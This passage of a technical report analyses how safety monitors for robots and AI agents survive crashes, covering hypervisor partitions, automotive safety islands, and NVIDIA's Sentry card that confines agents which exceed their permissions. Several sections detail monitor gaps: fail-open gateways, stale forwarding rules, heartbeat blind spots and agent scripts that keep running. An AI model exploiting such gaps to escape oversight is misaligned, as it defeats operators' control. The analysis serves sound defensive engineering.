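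The experiment therefore shows that partitions make timing much steadier under normal load. It provides less evidence about failures, because Yen and colleagues did not make the perception software leak memory or loop, and they timed the arm's controller, not its safety monitor. Ten minutes is also too short to find a delay that occurs once a day. They do not say how much of the improvement came from dedicated cores and how much from less competition for the cache and memory, or whether the isolated controller ran on a main core or the real-time core, both of which an engineer would need to know to copy the result.

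### A partition that controls the motors and brakes

Jiao has three partitions. One runs Linux, which hosts the perception software and the users' own programs, another controls the arm in real time, and the third, the Safe IO Cell, acts as the safety monitor. The Safe IO Cell directly controls the electrical lines that enable the motors, engage the brakes and trigger the emergency stop. If it switches off the motor-enable line, the motors lose power regardless of what commands arrive over the network.

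The Safe IO Cell checks heartbeats against time limits that the operator can set, and commands against permitted ranges. It can restrict the robot's operation or bring it to a safe state. After a stop, an operator has to acknowledge the fault before the robot can move again. This avoids the mistake in the industrial gauge, where crashed code cancelled the safe state.

With this arrangement, the monitor can put the arm into its safe state without going through Linux or the arm's controller. But the monitor still depends on the same chip, hypervisor and power supply. The researchers do not explain what happens if the Safe IO Cell itself hangs. An output pin usually keeps its last setting when the software behind it stops, so the motors would probably stay enabled. The circuit could require a regular pulse, rather than a steady signal, to keep the motors enabled, so that a hang would disable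 them.

The heartbeats may leave another gap. In the design as described, the arm's controller sends them to Linux, and the Safe IO Cell monitors them. Linux sends the controller changes to settings such as force limits, and if no valid change arrives, the controller keeps the last good settings. This is sensible for a force limit, but a Linux crash may then look the same as a period with no changes. A robot that relied on a neural network in Linux to spot people would also need a regular heartbeat from that network.

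### Messages over a channel that nobody trusts

Jailhouse lets the partitions exchange messages through shared memory but doesn't check what they write there. Yen and colleagues therefore follow the "black channel" principle from the safety standard IEC 61508, which assumes that the channel may damage, lose, delay, repeat or reorder any message. The sender adds information that lets the receiver detect each of these faults, so nobody has to prove that the channel works.

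Every message in Jiao carries a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp. The checksum is a number calculated from the message's contents, so if they change on the way, it almost certainly no longer matches.

| Fault | How the receiver detects it | Response if it happens briefly | Response if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged message | Checksum | Discard and retry | Safe stop |
| Repeated or reordered message | Sequence number | Discard | Restricted operation |
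| Late message | Timestamp | Restricted operation | Safe stop |
| Lost message | Time limit or missing heartbeat | Retry | Safe IO Cell overrides the controller |

Suppose the AI software sends a speed limit in message 41 and a lower one in message 42, and then a fault puts message 41 back into shared memory. Message 41 still has a correct checksum and may be only a few milliseconds old, but the receiver rejects it because it has already accepted message 42. The sequence number would also have exposed the pendulum's stale voltage in the Pisa design.

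These checks cannot detect an unsafe value that was sent correctly, so the monitor still needs its range check. The timestamps also rely on the accuracy of a clock that both partitions use. If that clock ran 33 per cent slow, like the timer in the seL4 project, a receiver that rejects messages older than 50 milliseconds would accept some that were almost 75 milliseconds old. The researchers left systematic fault injection (causing faults on purpose to see whether the checks catch them) for future work.

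### What happens when Jailhouse's Linux crashes

In Jiao, the Linux partition that runs the perception software and users' programs also started the Jailhouse hypervisor and manages the other partitions. It is the partition most likely to crash. According to Siemens, Jailhouse needs no outside support once it is running, so the other partitions should survive its crash.

In March 2018, an engineer asked what would happen if this Linux crashed. Devshatwar (2018) forwarded the exchange to the project's mailing list in *Reference about Jailhouse w/out Linux*. Kiszka answered that the safety partitions keep running but lose any services Linux provided. If one of them also crashes, nothing can restart it. He recommended that the safety partitions monitor Linux and, if it fails, shut the whole system down safely or restart it.

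An older version of Jailhouse's *Hypervisor Interface for Cells* states that only the processor cores belonging to the Linux partition can create, start or destroy a partition. In the fault tests by Cinque and colleagues, the FreeRTOS partition that started but did nothing worked again only after someone destroyed and recreated it, which is impossible if Linux is dead. A monitor cannot restart itself either, because Jailhouse gives a partition no way to do so. For this reason, Kiszka (2017), in *x86/jailhouse*, changed Linux so that a copy in one of the other partitions halts instead of trying to reboot.

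None of this tests whether a Linux crash changes the timing of other partitions. Cinque and colleagues disturbed the hypervisor but never crashed the Linux that had started it. An engineer could test this by deliberately causing a kernel panic in Linux, as de Niz and colleagues did with their hypervisor, while another partition records whether its timing changes.

A Linux system that is still running but out of control may be more dangerous than one that has crashed. A single Linux command, "jailhouse disable", shuts down the hypervisor and destroys the other partitions, including the monitor. However, a partition can refuse a shutdown request and block changes to the configuration. Kiszka calls this the safety model, in which chosen partitions vote on management decisions, and contrasts it with an open model that is sufficient only if the operator trusts Linux. A partition has no vote if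 it has the "passive" setting or has reported its own failure, so an engineer should check that the monitor's partition can vote and votes no.

Keeping the AI out of the managing partition would be safer still. Kiszka suggests that a small real-time system, simple enough to certify, could start the hypervisor instead of Linux. The AI container could then run in an ordinary partition, with no control over the others.

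### Quest-V, where each partition schedules itself

Quest-V, the system that guaranteed its partitions processor time in the driving simulator, has no managing partition once it is running. *A Virtualized Separation Kernel for Mixed-Criticality Systems* (West, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how Quest-V gives each partition its own small hypervisor, with less than 4 KB of code. Each partition has its own cores and devices and schedules its own programs. The hypervisors set up the partitions, open communication channels and handle faults. In normal operation, a partition called on its hypervisor only once every three to five minutes.

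Inside a partition running Quest, the system's own real-time kernel, each program gets a budget of C milliseconds in every period of T milliseconds. If n programs share a core, and leaving aside the time for device drivers, all of them are certain to get their budgets as long as

C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

For three programs, the right-hand side is about 0.78. A monitor that needs 4 milliseconds in every 20, a motor controller that needs 2 in every 10 and a logger that needs 30 in every 100 add up to 0.7, so they fit. A logger stuck in a loop would use up its 30 milliseconds and then drop to a lower priority until its budget returned.

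Quest-V also handles the shared cache differently from fixed colouring. It estimates how much of the cache each program occupies and then adjusts the colours to match. If the cache has room for S blocks of data, and a program occupies E of them, the new estimate after a short interval is

E + (1 − E/S) × own misses − (E/S) × others' misses.

A miss occurs when requested data is not in the cache, so it has to come from main memory and replaces something already cached. In an example with invented numbers, a monitor occupies 40,000 of 100,000 blocks and has 5,000 misses, while programs on other cores have 20,000. The monitor's misses gain it 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,000 blocks, and the other programs' misses take away 0.4 × 20,000 = 8,000. The monitor is left with about 35,000 blocks, from which the system can infer that the other programs are crowding it out.

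On a four-core computer, a Linux program searching for prime numbers ran about 2 per cent slower when three other Quest partitions were present. West and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to competition for the cache and memory. But the program needs little memory, and the researchers had not yet added controls for the shared memory path, so a partition that used memory heavily could cause a larger slowdown.

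They also tested a fault in which one partition's network driver failed, overwrote a message channel and tried to corrupt the other partitions' memory. That partition stopped receiving messages for a while, but the others carried on unaffected. In another test, a web server's network driver failed, and the server was working again in another partition in less than half a second. Restarting the whole computer could take close to a minute. Jailhouse would need its Linux partition for this kind of recovery, but in Quest-V the two partitions' hypervisors coordinate it themselves.

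The researchers triggered this recovery by hand because they had left fault detection out of their study. The hypervisor automatically detects forbidden memory accesses, but a program stuck in a loop makes none, so Quest-V would still need a watchdog or a safety monitor. Heartbeats from an AI container might also arrive late, because the container would probably run in Linux, and Quest-V guarantees timely messages between Quest partitions but not between Quest and Linux. Although each partition has its own hypervisor, all the hypervisors have the same hardware privileges, and West and colleagues concede that a failure in one threatens the others.

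## Separate safety processors and external watchdogs in vehicles and robots

Makers of cars and industrial robots often run the monitor on its own processor, so that it doesn't depend on a kernel or hypervisor shared with the AI. That processor may be a separate chip or a section of the main chip, known as a safety island. Manufacturers do this largely because two safety standards set out what they have to show before AI software and a safety function may share a computer.

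### What ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 require

ISO 26262 adapts the general standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. Both sort safety functions into integrity levels, with higher levels requiring more careful development and a lower rate of dangerous hardware failures. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and SIL 3 fewer than one in ten million. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year operates for 6 million hours in total, so a SIL 2 function could fail dangerously almost six times a year, while the limit for a SIL 3 function is 0.6 times a year.

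ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to D. Engineers derive the level from how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. Functions below ASIL A are labelled QM, for "quality managed", and need only ordinary quality control. The ASIL and SIL scales don't line up exactly. Stoppa, a safety architect at NVIDIA, puts ASIL D beside SIL 4 in *Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux while minimizing expectations from upstream kernel*, but warns that the mapping is not direct. Chip makers usually quote ASIL D together with SIL 3.

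A neural network, its libraries and an ordinary Linux kernel normally count as QM under ISO 26262, because nobody developed them to that standard's rules. Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* explains that when components with different levels share a system, ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in the less critical component must not cascade into the more critical one. This covers spatial and temporal isolation and the messages that pass between the two. In Stoppa's plainer wording, support for a safety feature cannot stop silently for longer than a given time. So the monitor may stop, provided that something detects this before the hazard develops.

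Freedom from interference covers only failures that spread from one component to another, so ISO 26262 requires a separate analysis of common-cause failures. The designer lists everything the two components share, such as power supply, clock, cooling and software, and shows how the design protects against a failure in each. The standard also allows a designer to divide a demanding safety requirement between the components, for example by assigning all of an ASIL D requirement to the monitor and leaving the AI at QM. The two must then be independent, so that no failure can spread between them and no single event can disable both.

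IEC 61508 offers a simple way to put a number on shared causes, called the beta factor (β). It is the share of one computer's dangerous failures that also disable the other. Suppose a robot has two computers that can each stop it, each fails dangerously at a rate λ of once per million hours, and technicians test both every T = 1,000 hours. The rate at which both are out of action is then roughly

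λ²T + βλ.

The first term, for two unrelated failures, is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If β is 2 per cent (an invented but plausible figure), the second term is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, twenty times as large. Better computers would hardly change the total, but separating their power supplies might reduce it.

### NVIDIA's safety island

In 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines its IGX Thor computer with safety software. The Thor chip has 14 main processor cores and a GPU for the AI. It also has a functional safety island, which, according to NVIDIA's June 2026 product brief, is a redundant set of processors with onboard memory and its own power rail and clocks.

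NVIDIA's documentation for Orin, the previous chip, is more detailed. *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* lists four pairs of processor cores running in lockstep, each with 512 KB of fast memory, plus 3 MB that they share. The island has its own clock crystal and firewalls that block access from the rest of the chip.

Two cores in lockstep execute the same program, and a circuit compares their results. Texas Instruments (2022) describes the second core's logic as a check on the first. If a stray particle corrupts a calculation in one core, their results differ and the circuit raises an error. Lockstep does not detect a software bug or a wrong number in memory that both cores read, because both cores then produce the same wrong result. On Texas Instruments' chips, the designer can instead set the cores at start-up to work separately, which gives more computing power but removes the check.

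Texas Instruments says that its island can continue safety-critical work if the main part of the chip crashes, hangs or needs a reset. NVIDIA designed its island for the same purpose. Thousands of fault detectors across the Thor chip, among which NVIDIA lists a watchdog for GPU programs, report to the island through hardware, without help from Linux. The island then alerts a safety microcontroller on the board outside the chip.

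NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps* describes that last link for the automotive version of Thor. During normal operation, an error pin on the chip switches constantly between high and low, and the microcontroller checks it every millisecond. The two also exchange messages every 10 milliseconds. A pin that sticks in either position counts as an error, so the microcontroller does not mistake a failed island for a working one. For the warehouse robot, detecting a halted AI container takes 180 milliseconds, waiting for the next message takes up to 10, and the brakes take 100. The total is at most 290 milliseconds, against a limit of 300.

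That sum holds only if the island watches for heartbeats. If a program on the main processors detects its own error, its report goes through a library and a Linux kernel driver before reaching the island, according to NVIDIA's *Error Reporting*. A kernel panic cuts this route, so the island has to infer the failure from missing heartbeats. In NVIDIA's automotive software, the program on the island that decides which errors are critical is only a placeholder, and the vehicle's builder must write the real one. NVIDIA can therefore supply the check that the main processors are still running, but coverage of other faults depends largely on the builder.

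### What the island shares with the rest of the chip

The island depends on the main part of the chip to start. On Orin, the chip's ordinary bootloader copies the island's software into place, so a fault early in start-up could leave the machine without the island. The island has no permanent storage. It can pass status records to the microcontroller, which the customer can program to save them. Otherwise, the machine would lose the evidence of a crash when it restarted, as the Camry did.

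Main memory also links the island to the main processors. On Thor, they communicate through a reserved area of it, according to NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*. On Orin, designers could also put some of the island's own code and data in main memory, but they would lose part of the protection that the onboard memory provides. When Thor reports a memory error that it cannot correct, the chip undergoes a hard reset, and the microcontroller stops exchanging messages with the island until the reset is over. The island is presumably down during the reset too, which leaves the microcontroller as the only monitor.

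Error reports can also get lost. NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting*, written for Orin, warns that the reporting path for errors from some storage devices holds only one error at a time, so a critical error that occurs while a minor one is in transit may go unreported. NVIDIA suggests treating every error from those devices as the worst possible one.

Even the microcontroller is not fully isolated. On the Orin version of IGX, it is always on and directly controls the main chip's power, according to NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*. But NVIDIA's *Software Safety Components* states that the board's management controller, which runs Linux, can reset the microcontroller and replace its software. An engineer would want to lock that access before relying on the microcontroller as the final safeguard.

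### A forklift command that has to pass through Linux

A well-isolated monitor can still lack a way to reach the safe state, as in NVIDIA's reference design for warehouses. Cameras on the building watch a forklift that loads trailers, and neural networks locate the forklift and any people. When the forklift enters an empty trailer, the system switches off, or mutes, the forklift's own safety function. It must switch the function back on when the forklift leaves or a person appears.

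NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* lets the customer run the program that makes this decision on the safety island. The island then sends the decision back to the main processors, where a Linux program called fsicom-agent sends it over the network to a receiver for the forklift. If Linux crashes while the safety function is muted, the island can no longer send the command to restore it.

The receiver then has to detect the silence itself. It counts the first missed heartbeat 5 seconds after the last one arrived, and another every 5.5 seconds. By default it raises a fault at the tenth miss, which takes

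5 + 9 × 5.5 = 54.5 seconds.

Even with the limit set to a single miss, the fault would take 5 seconds to trigger. The guide's sample commands set the limit to 100, which delays the fault by about nine minutes, though NVIDIA warns against that setting in production. The receiver is also only a placeholder for the forklift's side, and a manufacturer would write its own. But anyone who copied these timings would have a monitor that kept running on its island while leaving the forklift unprotected for most of a minute. The island has its own input and output hardware, so a designer could wire it to the forklift's controller without going through Linux.

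Messages from the island also carry a timestamp of zero, which NVIDIA says is expected. The receiver can still use sequence numbers to reject repeated messages, but it cannot use timestamps to detect late ones, which the black-channel checks in Jiao could do.

After a fault, the decision program holds the safe state until it receives an explicit release request, and it refuses the request if the fault is still present. NVIDIA tells operators to check the trailer before requesting release, because the program cannot see the work area. However, the receiver automatically sends a release request when it restarts. If the original fault has cleared by then, the safe state ends even if no one has checked the trailer. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, support for the island arrived in an early-access release, and some of that release's features were not fit for production.

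Customers can also buy IGX Thor with a hypervisor that divides the main processors between Linux and QNX, a real-time operating system. A monitor in the QNX partition should survive a Linux panic, but QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* notes that software manages this separation. The safety island would still be available if the hypervisor failed.

### Red Hat's single kernel

Red Hat sells a Linux for cars that runs safety functions and all other software on one kernel. The less critical software, which would include an AI container, runs in a container called the QM partition. Red Hat hides from this partition any device, network interface or shared memory not listed in its configuration. Safety applications run outside it. The arrangement resembles running an AI container and its monitor on one Linux server, but Red Hat also argues that the kernel can be trusted with both.

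The company has qualified the parts of the kernel that safety applications use to ASIL B. It leaves unneeded code out of the product and analyses the rest to check that it cannot disturb the safety applications. Partners who supply their own drivers must certify them to at least ASIL B. Red Hat then tests for three kinds of interference:

- **Memory.** A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of odd requests, exercises every system call available to the QM partition. The kernel in this test has an error detector, KASAN, built in to catch illegal memory accesses.
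- **Time.** Engineers measure the delays of safety applications while a suite of system-call tests loads the QM partition.
- **Resources.** They check that whatever they allocated to safety functions stays available under the same kind of stress.

These tests resemble the failures of an AI container more closely than the ten-minute recording of Jiao's robot arm does, because they deliberately overload the untrusted side. They can still miss a bug that needs a rare combination of events, and the test kernel with its error detector runs at a different speed from the kernel in the car. Red Hat also relies on an external hardware watchdog, rated ASIL B, as the final safeguard if the kernel panics.

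### Which claims an outside assessor has checked

Most of these statements come from companies describing their own products. The exceptions are mainly certificates, which show that an assessor accepted the evidence for a defined set of uses. They do not give the public a measurement of what happens when an AI container crashes.

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Thor's island is suitable for SIL 3, the rest of the chip for SIL 2 | NVIDIA | NVIDIA lists an inspection report by TÜV Rheinland, a testing company |
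| The island keeps working when the main processors hang | Texas Instruments, NVIDIA (as a design aim) | No test found |
| Texas Instruments' island reaches ASIL D and SIL 3 for random hardware faults | Texas Instruments | No test found |
| Red Hat's system meets ASIL B | Red Hat | exida, a certification company, certified it |
| Red Hat's tests show no unacceptable interference | Red Hat | Part of the case that exida assessed; no results found |

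The exida certificate is the strongest of these. In January 2025, exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) carried Red Hat's announcement that the components separating critical from uncritical software had been certified. That May, Murrali (2025) reported the certificate for the whole system in *Red Hat Achieves Milestone With ASIL-B Certified In-Vehicle Operating System*. The certificate covers the system as a "safety element out of context", meaning that Red Hat assumed how a car would use it. The carmaker has to check that those assumptions hold, including that the watchdog is present.

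NVIDIA describes its development process as compliant with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, but for random hardware failures it claims only ASIL B for the chip as a whole. The company also runs its own inspection laboratory for its customers' products. An outside body accredits the laboratory, but customers still take its report to a certification agency for final approval.

### Should the protection sit inside the kernel or outside it?

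Red Hat tries to show that its kernel won't interfere with safety applications. Stoppa rejects that kind of argument for the most demanding uses. In his 2025 slides, he criticises solutions that rely on probability, non-deterministic tests or a vendor's discovery that everything was "luckily" safe already, though he names no company. He says Linux has no internal barriers, so any part of the kernel can corrupt any driver or process. New versions appear about every two months, too often for anyone to qualify the whole kernel each time.

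One remedy is to run the monitor outside the kernel, in a hypervisor, another partition or a safety island. Koopman's point about the Camry, that a region cannot reliably detect its own faults, supports this. If the kernel has no access to the monitor, a kernel bug cannot overwrite it and a panic cannot stop it.

Stoppa (2026), in *NVIDIA Linux For Safety*, accepts that such an observer is out of the kernel's reach but has two objections. The first is delay, because each check needs a round trip to the observer. This hardly matters for heartbeats, since Jailhouse's developers measured replies from another partition within 6 microseconds. It matters more if the observer has to approve operations the kernel performs constantly. For example, a hypothetical workload of 100,000 approvals a second, at 3 microseconds each, would take up 30 per cent of a processor core.

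The second objection is that an observer can miss kernel errors, because the kernel's fastest code does not report what it does. If the kernel mistakenly gives the same memory to the monitor and to an AI process, the heartbeats may continue while the AI process overwrites the monitor's data. To catch this, an observer would have to take over the kernel's work piece by piece, and Stoppa compares the result to the ship of Theseus.

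His alternative is to build protected regions, called contexts, inside the kernel. They work like this:

1. The kernel divides memory into pools, one for each context. Context 0 is ordinary Linux, including the AI container's drivers, and contexts 1 and 2 hold more critical data.
2. Each processor core uses a memory map that matches the context of the thread it is running. Any context can read all the data, but can write only to its own pool and to less critical ones.
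3. If a faulty driver in context 0 tries to write to the monitor's data in context 2, the processor's memory hardware blocks the write.
4. When critical code calls an ordinary kernel function, such as the one that writes log messages, extra instructions first drop the thread to context 0 and restore its context afterwards. Engineers then don't have to qualify that function.
5. A small, qualified checker inspects each piece of memory that the ordinary kernel hands to critical code. It confirms that the memory comes from the right pool and that nobody else is using it.

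A monitor inside context 2 can read everything the kernel can, at full speed. Stoppa argues that it needs the memory protection even if it only checks timing, because a stray write could otherwise change the records it uses to decide whether a task is late. Writing the monitor in a safer programming language would not help, since the kernel could still corrupt it.

Contexts do not keep a monitor running through a kernel panic, though, because they all share one kernel. A loop with interrupts disabled would also hold its core regardless of the memory map. Stoppa doesn't dispute this, and he wants a hardware watchdog that no software can reach as the root of a chain in which each layer checks the one above it. The design also depends on a hypervisor to protect some of the processor's settings. So the two camps agree on an outside timer but disagree about where the detailed checks belong.

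An outside observer seems the better choice for an AI container that crashes or hangs, because the worst of these failures take down the whole kernel. Contexts would be most useful against a driver that corrupts the monitor and keeps running. There is little evidence for them so far. Stoppa calls the features demonstrators, warns against drawing conclusions about performance, and in 2025 was still asking how to get the code accepted into standard Linux. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to pursue them, since it already sells a safe system without Linux but finds that many customers want Linux anyway.

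### A power dip, a stopped clock and a hung kernel

The choice between an on-chip safety island and an external watchdog chip depends on the type of failure. The following comparison is based on the designs described above, not on tests. It assumes the warehouse robot has a Thor-like chip with a safety island that receives the AI container's heartbeats. A separate watchdog chip, with its own clock and voltage regulator, monitors the island's error pin. The motors stay enabled only while the watchdog chip keeps sending pulses.

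If all the robot's motors start together, they can pull the battery voltage down for a few milliseconds. The island has its own power rail, so it survives a fault that affects only the main processors' supply, but both rails draw on the same battery. If the voltage drops too far, the island resets along with the main processors and the pin stops switching. The watchdog chip may last longer if its regulator tolerates a deeper dip. On the Orin version of IGX, the microcontroller has a dedicated regulator certified to ASIL D, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Features*. If the watchdog chip also loses power, its pulses end and the motors switch off, which is safe only if the robot has brakes that engage when the power fails.

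**Clock failure.** If the main processors' clock stops, the island keeps running on its own crystal and detects the missing heartbeats. The chip's clock monitors should alert the island sooner. If the island's crystal fails, the pin stops changing and the watchdog chip reacts within milliseconds. If the watchdog chip's clock fails, its pulses stop, which stops the motors.

If the Linux kernel hangs, the island keeps running and detects the missing heartbeats within 180 milliseconds. The watchdog chip doesn't detect the hang, because the island is healthy and keeps switching its pin. Toyota's timer interrupt had the same flaw, but here the signal that hides the failure comes from outside the failed system. The designer can avoid this by making the island stop switching the pin whenever the heartbeats stop. Alternatively, the monitor software on Linux can restart a second external timer directly.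 If that timer had a limit of 160 milliseconds, the robot would stop within 260 milliseconds.

| Failure | On-chip safety island | External watchdog chip |
|---|---|---|
| Dip in the main processors' supply only | Keeps running and reports it | Learns of it from the island |
| Dip in the whole board's supply | Probably resets | May keep running; motors switch off either way |
| Main clock stops | Keeps running and detects it | Learns of it from the island |
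| Island's clock stops | Stops | Detects the frozen pin |
| Linux kernel hangs | Detects missing heartbeats | Detects it only if the island freezes the pin or Linux restarts a timer on it |

Unlike a plain timer, the island can also check the AI's outputs and slow the robot down before a stop is necessary. But its own software can hang. The island's watchdog timer can be set to at most 255 milliseconds on Thor, down from 512 on Orin. Even that is too long here, because with another 100 milliseconds for the brakes, the robot would need 355 to stop. An engineer would have to set the timer to less than 200 milliseconds or rely on the external chip to detect the hang.

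## A monitor on a separate data-centre card: Nvidia's Sentry

A safety island still shares a chip with the AI it watches. In a data centre, the operator can run the monitor on a separate card inside the server, with its own processors, memory and operating system. On 28 September, NVIDIA (2026) announced a design of this kind, the Open Agent Safety Platform. Its two main parts are OpenShell, open-source software that confines an AI agent on the server's main processor, and Sentry, a monitor that runs on a card called BlueField-4.

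NVIDIA designed the platform to control agents that exceed their permissions, so most of its claims concern security. A separate card should also help when an agent's software breaks. NVIDIA calls Sentry a "watchdog", but describes a monitor that inspects traffic and enforces rules, unlike a watchdog timer, which runs a countdown.

### The agent, the model and the card between them

An AI agent consists of a model and a program that sends the model a description of the task, receives the next action, carries it out and reports the result. In NVIDIA's design, the agent program runs on a Vera CPU and the model runs on other machines, so the program needs the network at every step. The BlueField-4 card sits on the only path between the program and the model. If the card blocks that path, the program gets no further instructions.

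NVIDIA (2026) lists four components of OpenShell. A sandbox limits the agent's access to files and processes. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests and controls its use of passwords and keys. A gateway starts and stops sandboxes and distributes the rules. A policy prover checks that those rules never grant more than the organisation allows. According to Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?*, OpenShell enforces the file limits with Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel. OpenShell therefore depends on the host's kernel, as ordinary containers do.

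BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), which NVIDIA defines as a programmable processor that combines a CPU, a fast network interface and special-purpose circuits. It is both the server's network card and a small computer. Tetrate, a company that works with the open-source network proxy Envoy, ran it on the previous generation, BlueField-3. That card had 16 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and its own copy of Ubuntu Linux.

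Sentry's gateway, DOCA Tower, is also built on Envoy. According to NVIDIA (2026), the gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. A second service, DOCA Argus, runs on the card and reads the memory of the agent's environment, so it can check which container is running without relying on the agent's reports. Specialised AI models can also look for messages that don't fit the agent's task. If they run on the same GPUs as the agent's model, the sharing problems described earlier apply.

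### A leak, a loop and a crash

If the agent's container leaks memory until the host runs out, Sentry keeps running because the card has its own memory. OpenShell's supervisor might not, because the host's kernel could kill it. If the supervisor were killed, the agent would lose its network access, because the supervisor is its only route out, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. Its file limits would remain, because the kernel applies Landlock rules to a process for as long as the process runs.

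However, Sentry might not detect the leak. NVIDIA describes checks on the container's identity and the integrity of its processes, and a leaking program could pass both. Argus could in principle read the kernel's memory counters, but NVIDIA does not present it as a tool for that.

A leak can also reach the card through the network, because a proxy uses some memory for every open connection. If a faulty agent opened 1,000 connections a second and never closed them, and each connection took 100 KB on the card (both figures are invented), they would fill 32 GB in a little over five minutes. A limit on each agent's connections would prevent this, just as a cgroup limit contains an ordinary leak.

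An agent stuck in a silent loop sends the card nothing, but a working agent may also be silent for an hour while it waits for a long calculation. Unlike the warehouse robot, it does not act at regular intervals. The operator could make the agent program send a heartbeat from its main loop, but NVIDIA does not appear to describe one.

If the loop does send requests, the card receives all of them but may permit each one, because a rule that allows a request once will normally allow it again. An agent that repeats a request every two seconds sends 1,800 in an hour. If the operator has set a limit of 30 identical requests, it would stop the agent after about a minute.

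A loop could also delay the checks on other agents. NVIDIA says that Sentry enforces its rules at the full speed of the network. In Tetrate's test, though, the detailed rules ran as software on the card's processor cores, and only the encryption ran on dedicated hardware. If Sentry's gateway works the same way, the checks on all of a server's agents share those cores.

When the agent program crashes, the host's kernel closes its connections, which the card can detect at once. But scripts the agent started may keep running. Suppose one has ten minutes left of writing 20 records a second to a database on another server. It doesn't need the model, so blocking only the path to the model would let it write another 12,000 records. Blocking all the agent's traffic would stop these writes, and NVIDIA's diagram of the October version also shows the card connected to the agent's tools and data. A script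 that changes only local files would continue either way. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* says that Sentry can stop an agent as well as isolate it, but doesn't explain how the card would end a program on the host.

### When the host's kernel panics

A kernel panic on the host stops the agent, its local scripts and OpenShell. Sentry should keep running because the card has its own kernel. NVIDIA says its arrangement for running services directly on BlueField-4 adds no new dependencies on the host's operating system.

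The card would have to infer the panic from the host's lack of response. A panicked kernel doesn't close the agent's connections, so the gateway has to wait for a timeout. By then, little is left to stop on the host. Jobs that the agent started on other servers keep running, and the card cannot block traffic that doesn't pass through it.

The card could be more useful while the host restarts. Sentry can make network access depend on the container's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, and on the integrity of its processes. An operator could presumably add a rule that OpenShell must be running, so that an agent that started before it could not reach its model. This is the arrangement recommended earlier for a single Linux host, where the network stays closed until the monitor opens it, except that the card enforces the rule from outside the host's kernel.

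NVIDIA also says that Sentry keeps its activity records on the card. The agent's last requests should therefore survive a crash of the host.

### What the card shares with the host

NVIDIA builds BlueField-4 into the compute trays that slide into the racks of its Vera Rubin systems, so the card is not fully independent of the host, even though it has its own processor.

| Shared part | Possible failure | Effect on the monitor |
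|---|---|---|
| Power | The tray loses its supply | Card and host stop together |
| Chassis and cooling | The tray overheats | Both may slow down or shut off |
| Reset lines | Restarting the host also restarts the card | Monitoring stops during the restart |
| Management software | A faulty update reaches every card | Many monitors fail at once |

NVIDIA claims that the card's security holds "even if the host is compromised". Some crashes can disrupt the card more than such an attack, because a power failure or reset can stop the host and the card at once, while an attacker who controls the host's software still needs the server switched on.

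When a server restarts, it normally sends a reset signal to its plug-in devices. Depending on the card's design and settings, this signal may also restart the card's own processors, in which case the monitor could still be starting up when the agent comes back. Operators should test this before relying on the card.

Operators manage the cards from outside the server. In a deployment guide for Argus, NVIDIA sets up the cards through Redfish, a standard interface for controlling servers remotely, and manages the services through a Kubernetes cluster. If the cluster's control software fails, services already running on the cards should continue, but operators may be unable to change the rules or replace a failed service. If the gateway and Argus run as containers on the same card, they share a kernel, so a memory leak in one could lead the kernel to kill the other, as on an ordinary Linux host.

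NVIDIA also provides both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them, as Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls a serious flaw in NVIDIA's container software and warns that flaws in code that nearly every AI workload runs on become an industry-wide risk. If the host and the card both run Linux, one kernel bug could affect both, as it could on the Pisa rover.

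### When the card itself fails

Whether Sentry would fail closed, cutting the agent off, or fail open depends on which part of the card fails.

| What fails on the card | Probable effect on the agent's traffic |
|---|---|
| The whole card | Stops, because the network interface is on the card |
| The gateway program | Stops if the card still sends everything to the gateway; continues if a bypass exists |
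| The software that sets the forwarding rules | May continue under the last rules |
| A service that the gateway consults | Depends on the gateway's settings |

These effects are inferred from the design, not observed in tests. The third is the least obvious. WWT, a company that installs data-centre systems, explains that software on the card programs a hardware switch, which then forwards the traffic. If the software hangs, the switch may keep following its last instructions and forward an agent's traffic even after an operator has withdrawn the agent's permission.

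Envoy lets the operator choose what happens to a request when an outside service fails to answer. By default, it refuses the request if the authorisation service is unresponsive, but lets it through if the rate-limiting service is unresponsive. A gateway using these defaults could therefore let a looping agent keep sending requests while the rate limiter is down.

NVIDIA does not appear to have published what happens if Sentry's monitor dies. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell blocks any connection that its rules don't list, but that setting doesn't determine what happens when a monitor on the card dies. By contrast, *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for dangerous AI models that reboots into an offline mode if one of its own checks fails or the processor reports an unexpected hardware error.

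When a gateway fails closed, it interrupts many agents at once, because one card serves many agents. NVIDIA says a single rack of Vera processors can run more than 11,000 agent environments. If 64 cards served that rack, each would carry about 170. If the gateway on each card crashed once a week and took 30 seconds to restart (these figures are also invented), each crash would interrupt about 170 agents for 30 seconds. With a fail-open design, those agents would keep running unchecked, and some of the rack's agents would be unchecked for a total of 32 minutes a week.

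Most office agents can wait 30 seconds, so failing closed seems the better choice for them. The agent's software still has to handle interruptions partway through a task, such as a half-finished database update. Updates to the monitor's rules are a bigger risk. A faulty set sent to every card at once could cut off every agent in a company, so operators need the staged releases that CrowdStrike adopted after its outage.

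### Quarantine in milliseconds

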